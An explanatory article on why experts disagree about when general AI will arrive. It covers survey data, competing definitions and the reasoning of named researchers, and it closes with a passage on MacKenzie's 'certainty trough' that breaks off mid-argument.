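# Expert disagreement about when general AI will arrive, and what hands-on experience has to do with it

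## What experts disagree about, and who counts as an insider

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across nearly all intellectual tasks. Experts disagree about when it will arrive, even those who know the technology best. Both sides appeal to experience. Sceptics often argue that people who have built AI systems know how hard the remaining problems are, while staff at the leading laboratories argue that people who build the newest systems can see what is coming.

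By late 2026, forecasts for general AI ranged from 2027 to the middle of the century and beyond. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects superintelligence (AI well beyond the best human experts) in 2027. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gives 2040 as his median year for full automation. Both spoke to the podcast host Patel (2026) in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median forecast for machines outperforming people at every task was 2047, according to Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from the research organisation RAND.

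These figures are dates for different events, which explains part of the gap between them. Patel also gives both men's odds on a single event, a runaway acceleration of AI research that produces systems more competent than any human expert before 2029. Erdil puts the odds at around 20% and Kokotajlo at more than 50%. They do disagree, but much less than the thirteen years between their headline dates would suggest.

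### Whether, how and when

Arguments about AGI often conflate whether anyone can build it, whether present methods lead to it, and when it will arrive. In October 2026 the publication Cybernews asked about all three in an online survey of 103 researchers who had published on AI or machine learning, which Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* summarises. Only 3.9% thought AGI impossible. On methods, 52.4% said that AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough, 19.4% that present methods are enough and 26.2% that they might be. On timing, 22.3% said that AGI already exists, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five years, which together make up 66% of the sample. If everyone answered both questions, at least 19 of the 103 must believe both that AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough and that it is either here or at most five years off. A small online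 sample is a poor guide to what the field as a whole believes, but it is enough to show that researchers who think AGI needs a breakthrough do not always think it is far off.

Someone can believe that today's AI is missing an important idea and still expect general AI soon, if they expect AI to find that idea. Kokotajlo grants that current systems have serious limitations, such as the enormous amount of data they need in order to learn. But he thinks companies are close to automating AI research itself, and that such limitations will then disappear quickly. Erdil disagrees with him mainly about how fast AI could overcome these limitations, rather than about what they are. For the rapid progress Kokotajlo expects, better AI would have to keep getting more out of a fixed stock of chips and a roughly fixed stock of real-world data, over many rounds, before the gains ran out. Erdil thinks the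 evidence for this is thin and gives it a 10–20% chance over the next three years.

Voss (2026), in *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034*, reports on a March 2025 survey of 475 AI researchers by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scholarly society. In the survey, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. This result is about methods and doesn't show when the researchers expect AGI to arrive. Someone may also think current methods are sufficient and still expect a long wait, because chips run short, credit tightens or governments intervene.

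### What counts as general AI

The term AGI has no settled meaning. OpenAI's charter ties it to "most economically valuable work". ARC Prize, a foundation that builds tests of machine reasoning, defines it in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. A system that already had a vast stock of skills could meet OpenAI's standard but fail ARC Prize's if it learned new ones slowly.

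Surveys use more exact definitions. AI Impacts, a research group that polls authors at the main AI conferences, asks when there will be high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It asks separately about full automation of labour (FAOL), meaning that every occupation could be automated. Both definitions concern what machines could do, whether or not anyone uses them to do it. Sarma and colleagues depart from the survey's definition by describing FAOL as also requiring economic deployment. Language models drafted most of their paper, though the authors checked the text. The paper also includes an older, weaker definition of HLMI from a survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, which requires only that machines can carry out most professions as well as a typical human.

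HLMI and FAOL both cover physical work, such as plumbing and nursing, as well as desk work, such as accountancy. Other definitions cover only desk work. Any one forecaster's date for all work must be at least as late as their date for desk work, because machines that can do all work can also do all desk work. Uncertainty can make the median date for all work later than the date for either part. Suppose a forecaster gives even odds that machines will master desk work by 2040, and even odds that they will master physical work by 2040. If the two are independent, the chance of both by 2040 is 0.5 × 0.5, or 25%, so the median for all work falls after 2040. If the same advances drive both, the chance of both is closer to 50%, but it cannot be higher.

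That ordering may not hold across different forecasters. The forecasting platform Metaculus uses a four-part definition of AGI that includes robotic manipulation. In *Shrinking AGI timelines*, the careers organisation 80,000 Hours considers this definition too strict, because robotics lags behind other abilities, and also too loose, because it doesn't require long independent projects or new scientific insight. *My AI Opinions*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, uses a standard that excludes physical work, AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) use a still narrower milestone, the "superhuman AI researcher", which arrives roughly when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human team working without AI.

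| Milestone | Includes physical work? | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman AI researcher | No | Likely in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown (Lifland and colleagues) |
| AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | No | 50% by 2034 (Astral Codex Ten) |
| Metaculus's four-part AGI | Yes, robotic manipulation | 50% by 2033, as of February 2026 (80,000 Hours) |
| HLMI: every task | Yes | 50% by 2047, in the 2023 survey (Sarma and colleagues) |
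| FAOL: every occupation | Yes | 50% by 2116, in the same survey (Sarma and colleagues) |

The Metaculus forecasters expect general AI a year earlier than the blogger does, even though their definition includes robotics and the blogger's requires only desk work. Who is forecasting can therefore matter as much as what they forecast. The 69-year gap between the median forecasts for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labor (FAOL) is stranger, because both come from the same survey and an occupation is only a bundle of tasks.

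Experts can also seem to disagree when they don't, because there may be a long delay between AI gaining a capability and people using it. Astral Codex Ten gives even odds that more than ten years will pass between AI that *could* do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and AI that *does* even half of them. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, the Princeton computer scientist Narayanan (2026) argues that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. That could be true even if Kokotajlo is right about 2027.

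### What systems can do in late 2026

How people define AGI now matters in practice, because OpenAI has presented GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, as the start of the AGI era. The model was tested on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, in which a player has to explore, work out the goal and plan how to reach it. People can solve all of the games. ARC Prize published two scores for Astra, 62.7% and 99.9%, which differ because of the harness, the software that governs a model's tools and memory. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model selects. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's internal reasoning between requests and compresses long sessions, so that the model can reuse earlier work.

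The lower figure is the fair one for comparing Astra with other models. OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.8% on the Standard harness, according to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, so the advance is very large by either figure. ARC Prize nonetheless said it was "not claiming that it is AGI", and its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that the evidence for such a claim was still lacking. The games also don't show whether Astra meets OpenAI's own standard of economically valuable work. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) points out that OpenAI reported no result for Astra on GDPval, the company's test built from real occupational tasks.

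Astra is no longer the newest system. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has taken first place on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of many tests, with a score of 65, and that a security model from OpenAI has found 81 previously unknown serious flaws in the Firefox browser. Physical work has moved more slowly. The same article describes a Google DeepMind robotics model that sorts parts on live Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. That work is useful, but it is a single task, and the robot still sometimes fails.

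### Two meanings of confidence

People call a forecaster "confident about AGI" when she expects it soon, but also when she is sure of her date. Her median year, the year by which she thinks AGI is as likely as not to have arrived, measures only how soon she expects it. How sure she is shows in the spread of her forecast around that year. For a group, "median year" may mean the middle answer or the year at which the pooled forecast reaches 50%.

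Suppose two researchers, Anna and Ben, share a median estimate of 2040 for the arrival of AGI. Anna sees a 10% chance of AGI by 2035 and a 90% chance by 2050, while Ben's 10% and 90% years are 2028 and 2100. Anna therefore puts 80% of her probability within 15 years, and Ben spreads the same share over 72. Because Ben is less certain, he gives more probability than Anna to both early and late arrival. If we simplify by spreading each researcher's probability evenly between their stated years, Ben gives AGI a 33% chance of arriving by 2035, compared with Anna's 10%.

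Suppose 2050 passes without AGI. Anna had given that only a 10% chance. One miss does not prove her wrong, since one-in-ten events do happen, but she would have good reason to doubt the reasoning behind so narrow a range. Ben had given it about 43%, so he has little reason to question his method. But with every year up to 2050 ruled out, he has to move his median to the early 2080s and raise his chance that AGI takes until after 2100 from 10% to 23%. Someone who had trusted both forecasts equally should now favour Ben's over Anna's by 43 to 10, or a little more than four to one.

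Real forecasts often have a longer tail on the late side, as Ben's does. Astral Codex Ten puts the chance of AI that can do 90% of knowledge work at 25% by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045, and keeps some probability for much later dates in case "I'm fundamentally wrong about everything".

A spread is the right width if it is well calibrated, meaning that events given an 80% probability happen about 80% of the time. Checking calibration requires many forecasts with known outcomes, but AGI will arrive at most once. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses.

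### Degrees of closeness

An insider is someone who does or has done technical work on AI, which includes people who see very different things. Being close to the work also doesn't determine a person's opinion. Erdil works at a frontier laboratory, one of the companies that train the most capable models, and gives later dates than Kokotajlo, who left one. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

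The staff who train frontier models have the most direct experience. They use systems that the public has not seen, and they can watch how much those systems speed up their own research. 80,000 Hours says the leaders of these companies have the best view of the next generation and have been among the most accurate about recent progress, but it also notes that such companies attract optimists and have to raise money. Outsiders can rarely check what this group reports. In the autumn of 2026, four researchers from METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and concluded that AI development there was moving very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly thanks to help from AI. Anthropic redacted the most important evidence as proprietary, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). METR's estimate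 ranged from 1.3 to 3 times the historical pace, but it still led Lifland and colleagues to bring their forecasts forward to 2027.

Researchers who publish, many of them at universities, are a much larger and less selected group. They know the methods and their failures in detail, though mostly from published work and released models. Knowing one family of algorithms well is also a different skill from judging trends across the field.

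Engineers in neighbouring fields such as robotics deal with physical problems that desk workers can ignore, including friction, worn parts and objects in the wrong place. A robot that drops something cannot simply try again without consequences. These engineers' experience is highly relevant to HLMI and FAOL, but much less relevant to a definition that covers only knowledge work. Even Erdil, looking ahead to 2027, expects robots to fold laundry at roughly human speed, which is modest compared with what forecasters expect of software.

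Former practitioners no longer have an employer's product to defend, but their inside knowledge starts to go out of date as soon as they leave. Someone who left a laboratory two years ago has missed several generations of models, and someone who retired before the rise of large language models has experience with a different kind of system.

Heavy users who do no research on AI count as insiders only in the loosest sense, but they see how it behaves in ordinary work. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) defended his forecast of superintelligence by 2030 against a reader who used AI at work every day and wrote that "this is not what I am seeing at all". Patel replied that he uses it daily too. Two anecdotes cannot settle the matter, but usage records from inside the companies give the reader's view some support. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*,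 Naam argues from OpenAI's and Google's internal data that AI handles far shorter tasks in messy real work than its benchmark results imply. By his reading, the length of task that OpenAI's systems complete 80% of the time in actual use grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations from METR's benchmark had predicted. Naam used little or no data from Anthropic, which had not released comparable detail, so his evidence and METR's estimate come from different companies and different kinds of task.

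## What practitioners say their own work has taught them

Practitioners who forecast general AI from their own experience fall into roughly four camps. Some expect it within a few years. Some think it will take about a decade, because it needs much more engineering or a few new ideas. Others believe the field is pursuing the wrong approach. A fourth group thinks that general AI is very far off or that asking for a date makes little sense. The camps overlap, because people in different camps sometimes give the same range of years.

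### Within a few years

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, was a biologist before moving into AI in 2014. He co-wrote *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), which showed that a language model's prediction errors fall smoothly as developers add data, parameters and computing power. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he wrote that he could feel the pace of progress from inside Anthropic, where he could see the next few months of models taking shape. He thought "powerful AI", by which he means AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, might be only one or two years away but could take considerably longer.

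Amodei's later essays focus on how fast AI is advancing. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), he wrote that in four years AI had gone from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because it was getting better at building the next generation of AI, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he added that AI was passing human abilities "in domain after domain" and proposed laws that would include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

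That proposal makes Amodei's forecast harder to test. If governments or companies slow AI down on purpose and general AI comes late, the delay won't show that the technical problems were harder than he thought.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, traces his view to one night in mid-2023. A project called RLSlow had produced the first results that convinced him OpenAI could scale up reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) recalls that he and a colleague stayed at the office trying to take in the idea that they would see machines "meaningfully smarter than ourselves in our lifetime". He also writes that he strongly expects, based on "internal results", that progress could continue at this speed into recursive self-improvement. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the essay at length in a commentary with the same title.

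Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI closely, summarises this as an expectation of recursive self-improvement in a few years. Pachocki's wording is a little more careful. He says the pace *could* hold for that long, and that if development continues on its current path, the systems of the next few years will probably do more and more to drive their own development. He also thinks AI can become very useful or very dangerous without matching people at everything, so the date of AGI in the strict sense matters less to him than to most forecasters.

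Outsiders can't inspect Pachocki's internal results, but OpenAI has published some related figures. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that by mid-August 2026 the company's research staff were using 3.1 days of work by AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) for every day of human work. People still had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours.

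Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gives the most precise forecast of the three, and he says it rests mainly on public information. He was a technology journalist before he went into AI policy, so he is close to the people who build frontier models but does not build them himself. In *Import AI 455* (2026), published on 4 May 2026, Clark gave a roughly 60% chance that by the end of 2028 a frontier model will be able to train its own successor with no human involved. He gave 30% for 2027. If that 30% covers everything up to the end of 2027, his figures imply about a 43% chance (30/70) for 2028 if no such model has appeared before then. Three days later, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quoted him as expecting progress to speed up further, if its pace changes at all.

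Clark starts with the parts of AI research that AI can already do. In one test, CORE-Bench, a system must reproduce a scientific paper's results using the paper's code. The best score on the hardest tasks rose from about 21.5% in September 2024 to 95.5% in December 2025. Anthropic also tests how much its models can speed up a small training program, and expects a person to need four to eight hours to make it four times faster. Its models achieved an average speedup of 2.9 times in May 2025 and 52 times in April 2026. AI did less well at improving small language models through further training, where the best systems scored 25–28% and versions made by human experts scored 51%.

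Clark then argues that most AI research is engineering. Researchers take a system that works, make it bigger, see what breaks, fix it and repeat. If so, AI could automate its own development without radical new ideas, though more slowly than with them. Clark acknowledges that creativity is the weak point. In May 2026 he saw only faint signs of it in AI, such as a project in which mathematicians used a Google model on about 700 open problems left by Paul Erdős. The model produced 13 solutions, one of which the mathematicians thought was mildly interesting. This is why he puts the chance of AI automating its own development at only 30% for 2027.

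Clark also says what would change his mind, and he does so more clearly than most forecasters. If no such model exists by the end of 2028, he will conclude that the current approach has a fundamental deficiency that people will have to fix. But the test only works if nobody deliberately slows the research, and Amodei, who runs the company Clark helped to found, now wants the law to slow it.

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who did much of the early work on modern neural networks, joined this camp after changing their minds. When Hinton left Google in May 2023, he told the *New York Times* that he used to think machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or even further. That month he gave a new estimate of 5 to 20 years, without much confidence. Bengio told a US Senate subcommittee in July 2023 that he and other leading researchers had once thought human-level AI was decades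 or even centuries away, and now thought it could take from a few years to a few decades. He also wrote that year that his 95% confidence interval for superhuman AI was 5 to 20 years.

Hinton's reasons came from his years of research on making computers learn more like brains, during which he began to suspect that the computers' way of learning was better. Many copies of one digital model can each train on different data and then share what they learned by combining the changes to their connections, while people have to pass on knowledge slowly, through language. He also pointed out that GPT-4 stored far more facts than any person, with perhaps a hundredth as many connections as a human brain.

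### About a decade

Andrej Karpathy was a founding member of OpenAI and led AI for Tesla's self-driving programme from 2017 to 2022. In an October 2025 interview with Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, he said that AI agents could not yet do the work of an employee or an intern. Fortune (2025) quoted him as saying, "Overall, the models are not there." He said the agents weren't intelligent enough, were poor at using a computer, and lacked continual learning, so nobody could tell them something once and expect them to remember it.

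Patel asked why this should take ten years and not one or fifty. Karpathy offered the figure as an intuition, drawn from about 15 years of hearing people make predictions and seeing how they turned out. He thought the problems were solvable but difficult, and said "if I just average it out, it just feels like a decade".

Some of Karpathy's intuition comes from his own false starts. At OpenAI he worked on Universe, a project to build an agent that could operate web pages with a keyboard and mouse. The agent learned by trial and error, but it pressed keys so aimlessly that it hardly ever earned a reward and had almost nothing to learn from. He now thinks the project came years too early, because such an agent first needs the knowledge a language model picks up from text. He told Patel that the field has repeatedly tried to build the complete thing before the parts were ready, and that some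 parts may still be missing.

Karpathy also draws on his experience with self-driving cars. He recalled a ride in an early Waymo around 2014 that went perfectly, yet more than a decade later he thought self-driving was still nowhere near finished. He explains the delay as a "march of nines". A system that works 90% of the time has one nine, a system that works 99% of the time has two, and each extra nine takes about as much work as the last. If a product needs six nines, a demonstration that works nine times in ten represents about a sixth of the work. Karpathy thought that Tesla had gained two or three nines in his five years there. At that rate, another five nines would take between 8 and 13 years.

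Reliability matters for office work too, because long tasks have many steps. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete a 100-step task without error only about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). With one more nine (99.9% per step), this rises to about 90%. This calculation assumes that one mistake ruins the task, but an agent that notices and repairs its mistakes will do better. Mistakes are also easier to tolerate in a draft report than in a moving car. And even if each nine takes the same amount of work, the nines will come faster if AI takes over some of the engineering, which is what Clark and Amodei are counting on.

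Karpathy had also tried coding agents on his own project, nanochat, a compact program for training a small chatbot. In October 2025 he said they had been of little use because they kept misreading his unusual code and pushing it towards the standard way of doing things.

In notes posted on 26 January 2026 (Exame, *Para um dos fundadores da OpenAI, o vibe coding mudou a setor*, 2026), Andrej Karpathy said he had gone from writing around 80% of his code by hand in November to having agents write around 80% of it in December. He called this the biggest change to how he works in roughly two decades of programming, according to The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"*. He still told people to watch the agents "like a hawk", because they made wrong assumptions and built on them, rarely asked for clarification, and wrote 1,000 lines where 100 would do.

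By early 2026 Karpathy had gone further, writing that "coding agents basically didn't work before December and basically work since" in a post quoted in NewsX's *Who is Andrej Karpathy?*. An agent had built a video dashboard for his home cameras in 30 minutes, a job that would have taken him a weekend three months earlier. But he said agents still needed human direction, judgement and taste, according to The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says programming is "unrecognizable" now that AI agents actually work*.

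Karpathy was careful, used the tools himself and reported accurately what they could do, but his report was out of date almost at once. He changed his mind about coding, but none of these articles gives a new date from him for AGI. He had also said that continual learning was missing, and better coding agents don't supply that unless they help researchers invent it.

Ilya Sutskever, who was OpenAI's chief scientist before Pachocki and now runs Safe Superintelligence, thinks the field needs new ideas more than new engineering. In November 2025 he told Patel that the years from 2020 to 2025 had been an age of scaling and that the field was returning to an age of research. His main complaint was that models generalise far worse than people do. He compared them to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and masters every trick, but has a less successful career than a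 classmate who practises for 100 hours and has a better feel for the subject. He later explained that he expected scaling to keep bringing improvements, but that something important would still be missing. He expected AI that can learn as well as a person to arrive in 5 to 20 years.

Hinton had given the same range as Sutskever, 5 to 20 years, in 2023. Counting from when each spoke, Hinton's window runs from 2028 to 2043 and Sutskever's from 2030 to 2045. People hear Hinton's estimate as a warning that AI is close and Sutskever's as a reason to doubt the hype, largely because Hinton was shortening his earlier estimate and Sutskever was criticising the method his listeners expected to succeed.

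### On the wrong route

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, ran AI research at Meta for years and left at the end of 2025 to start his own company. He thinks language models lack a world model, an internal simulation that lets animals and people predict what their actions will do. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), he proposed a system that learns to predict the world in abstract terms, ignoring unpredictable details, and then plans by comparing the likely results of different actions.

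LeCun argued in 2024 that text isn't enough, comparing the data used to train a large language model with what a young child sees. The model trained on about 2 × 10¹³ bytes of text, more than a person could read in 100,000 years. A four-year-old had taken in about 10¹⁵ bytes through the eyes, or 50 times as much. Raw bytes are a crude measure, though, because one moment of vision looks much like the next. And children who are blind from birth receive almost none of this data but still learn to reason.

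Richard Sutton helped found reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards by trial and error. He told Patel in September 2025 that language models learn to predict what a person would say, when they should learn to predict what will happen. He also argued that they have no goal in the world, so they get no signal of whether they acted well, and that they don't keep learning as they work.

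Patel put a version of this view to Karpathy a few weeks later, asking why AI shouldn't learn as animals do, by making sense of the world without anyone labelling it for them. Karpathy replied that a zebra runs after its mother minutes after birth, too soon to have learned how by trial and error, so evolution must have built the skill in. He sees training on internet text as a crude substitute for evolution. Patel was not fully convinced. Human DNA holds only about three gigabytes, which suggests to him that evolution passes on a way of learning more than knowledge itself. Sutton and Karpathy have both trained systems by reinforcement learning, but their disagreement here is about how animals learn, which is a question for biologists.

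Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who founded a machine-learning company and sold it to Uber, says that neural networks lack symbols, the abstract variables that let a person apply a rule to anything. His evidence goes back to a 1998 experiment in which he trained a small network to copy binary numbers, but showed it only even numbers, which all end in 0. When he gave it odd numbers, it generally got the last digit wrong, because it had learned to always put a 0 there. A child would have seen that the rule was to copy every digit. Today's models are vastly larger and trained on far more examples, so they fail in this way less often, but Marcus argues that they are still unreliable on problems unlike anything in their training.

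Developers have since changed the systems that these men criticise. They now use reinforcement learning to train models on mathematics and code, where a program can check the answer, and they let models run ordinary software, which works with symbols. Marcus claimed vindication in a 2025 essay, arguing that the newest models had improved by adopting the kind of hybrid he had long recommended. If critics can count such progress in their favour, better models can't easily prove them wrong.

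Researchers who think the field is taking the wrong approach do not necessarily expect general AI to arrive late. In October 2024 LeCun said that human-level AI would take several years, if not a decade, and that this was not far from the estimate of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Sutton has put the chance of reaching it by 2040 at 50%.

### Far off, or the wrong question

Rodney Brooks co-founded iRobot, which made the Roomba vacuum cleaner, and has spent about four decades getting robots to work in homes, factories and warehouses. In *Architects of Intelligence* (2018), Martin Ford asked him for the year by which there would be a 50 percent chance of AGI, and he answered 2200.

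In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025), Brooks criticised companies that hope to teach robots manual skills by showing them videos of people at work. Human hands contain about 17,000 touch sensors of one family alone, and people rely on them constantly, for example to feel that a glass is starting to slip. Videos don't record touch. AI learned to handle speech and images from huge stores of recorded sound and pictures, but nobody has a comparable store of touch data. Brooks also warns that large robots are dangerous. Doubling a robot's height while keeping its proportions makes it eight times as heavy, so it does far more damage when it falls. He therefore advises people to stay at least three metres away from a full-sized walking robot.

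He also warns, as Karpathy does, that a demonstration is a poor guide to when a product will follow. A company has to make the machine safe, cheap and reliable around people who didn't build it, and in his experience this takes much longer than inventing it. This is strong evidence about robots, but it has little bearing on Clark's forecast about AI research, which doesn't require physical work.

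Narayanan and his Princeton colleague Sayash Kapoor doubt that a date for AGI would be very useful. Narayanan expects no laboratory milestone to end human work suddenly. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between inventing a method, building products with it, and the slow process of organisations changing how they work. Electric motors gave factories little benefit for decades, until owners rebuilt their production lines around them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over a similar period. Their hands-on experience is mostly in checking other people's claims. In a 2023 study, they compiled evidence that machine-learning papers in 17 fields had reported inflated results because information about the right answers had leaked into the training data.

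Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute argues that people misjudge AI because they don't understand intelligence. In the 1980s she and Douglas Hofstadter built Copycat, a program that solved small puzzles such as "If *abc* changes to *abd*, what should *ijk* change to?" Even puzzles this simple took years of work. In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) she described four mistakes. People treat success at a narrow task as a first step towards general intelligence. They assume that whatever is easy for people is easy for machines. They use words like "understand" and "learn" for programs and are misled by them. And they think intelligence is entirely in the brain and doesn't need a body.

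Mitchell wrote this before ChatGPT, and AI has since become far more general than the systems she had in mind, which weakens the first criticism. The second has held up better, since GPT-6 Astra can solve unfamiliar games from scratch while a robot that sorts parts on a production line still makes the news.

### The argument from difficulty

Sceptics who appeal to experience usually have something like this in mind:

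1. People who have built AI systems know the remaining problems better than anyone else.
2. Those people find the remaining problems hard.
3. Problems that builders find hard take decades to solve.
4. Therefore general AI is decades away.

The first premise is reasonable. Karpathy could list what agents got wrong in October 2025 because he had used them for demanding work. Most builders would accept some version of the second premise too. Clark grants that AI has not yet shown transformative creativity, and Sutskever thinks something important is missing, but neither concludes that general AI is decades away.

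The argument fails at its third premise. Someone who knows that a problem is hard knows something about the effort it takes with today's methods and tools, but the time it takes also depends on how many people work on it, how good their tools become and whether somebody has a lucky idea. Karpathy's career contains a counterexample in each direction. Self-driving cars looked nearly finished in 2014 but were not. Coding agents looked hopeless for serious work in October 2025, but by December he was using them for most of his code.

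Staff at AI labs often make the opposite argument, that general AI must be near because the people building the newest systems see rapid progress. This argument has the same weakness. Pachocki can see how fast his models are improving, but not whether they will keep improving until they match people at everything.

A weaker version of the sceptics' argument still holds. People who have turned demonstrations into products know what a demonstration leaves out, such as rare failures, awkward users and the work of checking outputs. Their experience is a good reason to distrust any forecast that jumps from an impressive result to widespread use, but it isn't enough to work out how many years to add.

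### When practitioners change their minds

Forecasters who publish exact numbers leave a clearer record of their changes of mind than Karpathy or Hinton did. Ajeya Cotra works at METR, which measures AI models by their time horizon, meaning how long a human expert would need for the tasks a model completes about half the time. In January 2026 she predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. By 5 March she thought this forecast was much too conservative, because a model had already reached about 12 hours (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). That measurement was very rough, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

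Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland moved in the same direction that spring. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) brought forward Kokotajlo's median date for the "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. This milestone is reached when an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. The change came partly from data, since they now thought that time horizons were doubling about every four months rather than every five and a half. It also came partly from Kokotajlo's judgement. He had required AI to complete three-year tasks 80% of the time, but he cut this to one-year tasks because a new model had impressed him. At a steady doubling every four months, that cut alone brings the date forward by a little over six months.

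If a forecaster can tell that next year's evidence will probably make her expect AGI sooner, she should expect it sooner already. Someone who keeps having to move her dates earlier has therefore probably been too cautious, as Cotra says of herself. Kokotajlo, by contrast, pushed his dates back during 2025 before bringing them forward again. Public changes of mind are also a biased sample, since people seldom announce that their views haven't changed.

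### Language models and robots

All four camps include people who have built AI systems or studied them closely, so having experience can't explain why they disagree, though the kind of experience might. Amodei and Pachocki work on language models and expect rapid progress, while Brooks works on robots and expects general AI to take longer.

The pattern does not hold when people are grouped by what they have worked on. Sergey Levine, a roboticist at Berkeley and co-founder of Physical Intelligence, works as closely with robots as Brooks does. In September 2025 he told Patel that his median date for robots able to run a household entirely on their own was 2030.

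| Main experience | Person | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Language models | Amodei | "Powerful AI" possibly in one to two years (January 2026) |
| Language models | Sutskever | AI that learns as well as people in 5 to 20 years (November 2025) |
| Neural networks | Hinton | AI smarter than people in 5 to 20 years (May 2023) |
| Neural networks | LeCun | Human-level AI in several years to a decade (October 2024) |
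| Self-driving cars and language models | Karpathy | Agents that can work like employees in about a decade (October 2025) |
| Robots | Levine | Robots that run a household by 2030 (September 2025) |
| Robots | Brooks | AGI by 2200 (2018) |

The forecasts concern different events, and the seven well-known people who made them are not a representative sample. But the table does contradict the simple idea that working on language models makes people expect general AI soon and working on robots makes them expect it late, because the widest gap is between two roboticists. Some of that gap exists because they were asked different questions, since a household robot need not be able to do everything a person can. Their answers are also separated by seven years of progress.

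Hinton, Bengio and LeCun have even more in common. They won the same prize for the same line of research, and LeCun worked with each of the others early in his career. Yet large language models led Hinton and Bengio to expect general AI decades earlier than they had before, while LeCun concluded that these models would not lead to anything close to human intelligence.

People can draw opposite conclusions from the same test. Kapoor and Narayanan helped create CORE-Bench, and Kapoor declared it solved in December 2025. Clark uses the result as evidence that AI will soon automate AI research. The result does not undermine Kapoor and Narayanan's view that AI's effects will take decades, because that view depends on how quickly organisations change, which CORE-Bench does not measure.

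The kind of experience people have does seem to influence which obstacle they notice. Brooks worries about touch, Karpathy about reliability, Sutton about learning from rewards and Mitchell about analogy, and each of them spent years working on that problem. What they expect to happen next also depends on whether they think progress will remove the obstacle or be held up by it. Brooks thinks robots won't become dexterous until someone finds a way to collect data about touch, while Levine expects robots to collect the data they need once they are good enough to put to work.

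## Why closeness to a field might raise or lower confidence

Sociologists and psychologists have studied how experience affects confidence in fields as different as missile guidance, climate modelling and firefighting. Some of their theories imply that the people who do the work will doubt it most, and others that they will be too hopeful about it. Nobody designed these theories to explain forecasts of AGI, so they need some adjusting before they apply here.

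### The certainty trough

In *The Certainty Trough* (1998), the sociologist Donald MacKenzie called it an oversimplification to say that people trust a technology more the better they know it. His main example came from his earlier book *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), a history of how American and Soviet engineers learned to guide nuclear missiles.

These missiles steered by inertial guidance. Onboard gyroscopes and accelerometers measured every change in the missile's motion, and a computer calculated its position from these measurements, with little or no help from outside signals. The US military gave each type of missile an accuracy figure, the radius of a circle in which half of its warheads should land. The engineers who built the guidance systems knew how much judgement went into that figure. Test missiles flew from California to an atoll in the Pacific. In a war they would have flown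 over the Arctic, where nobody had ever tested them and the earth's gravity varies differently.

An article in The New York Review of Books describes the resulting dispute, which was about what specialists called bias, the distance between the centre of a cluster of warheads and the target. Suppose half of the warheads land within 200 metres of the centre of their cluster. If that centre is on the target, half also land within 200 metres of the target. If it is 400 metres away, only about 7% do, assuming the scatter follows a normal distribution. Engineers could measure bias on the test range and correct for it, but they could not be sure that the same correction would work over the Arctic.

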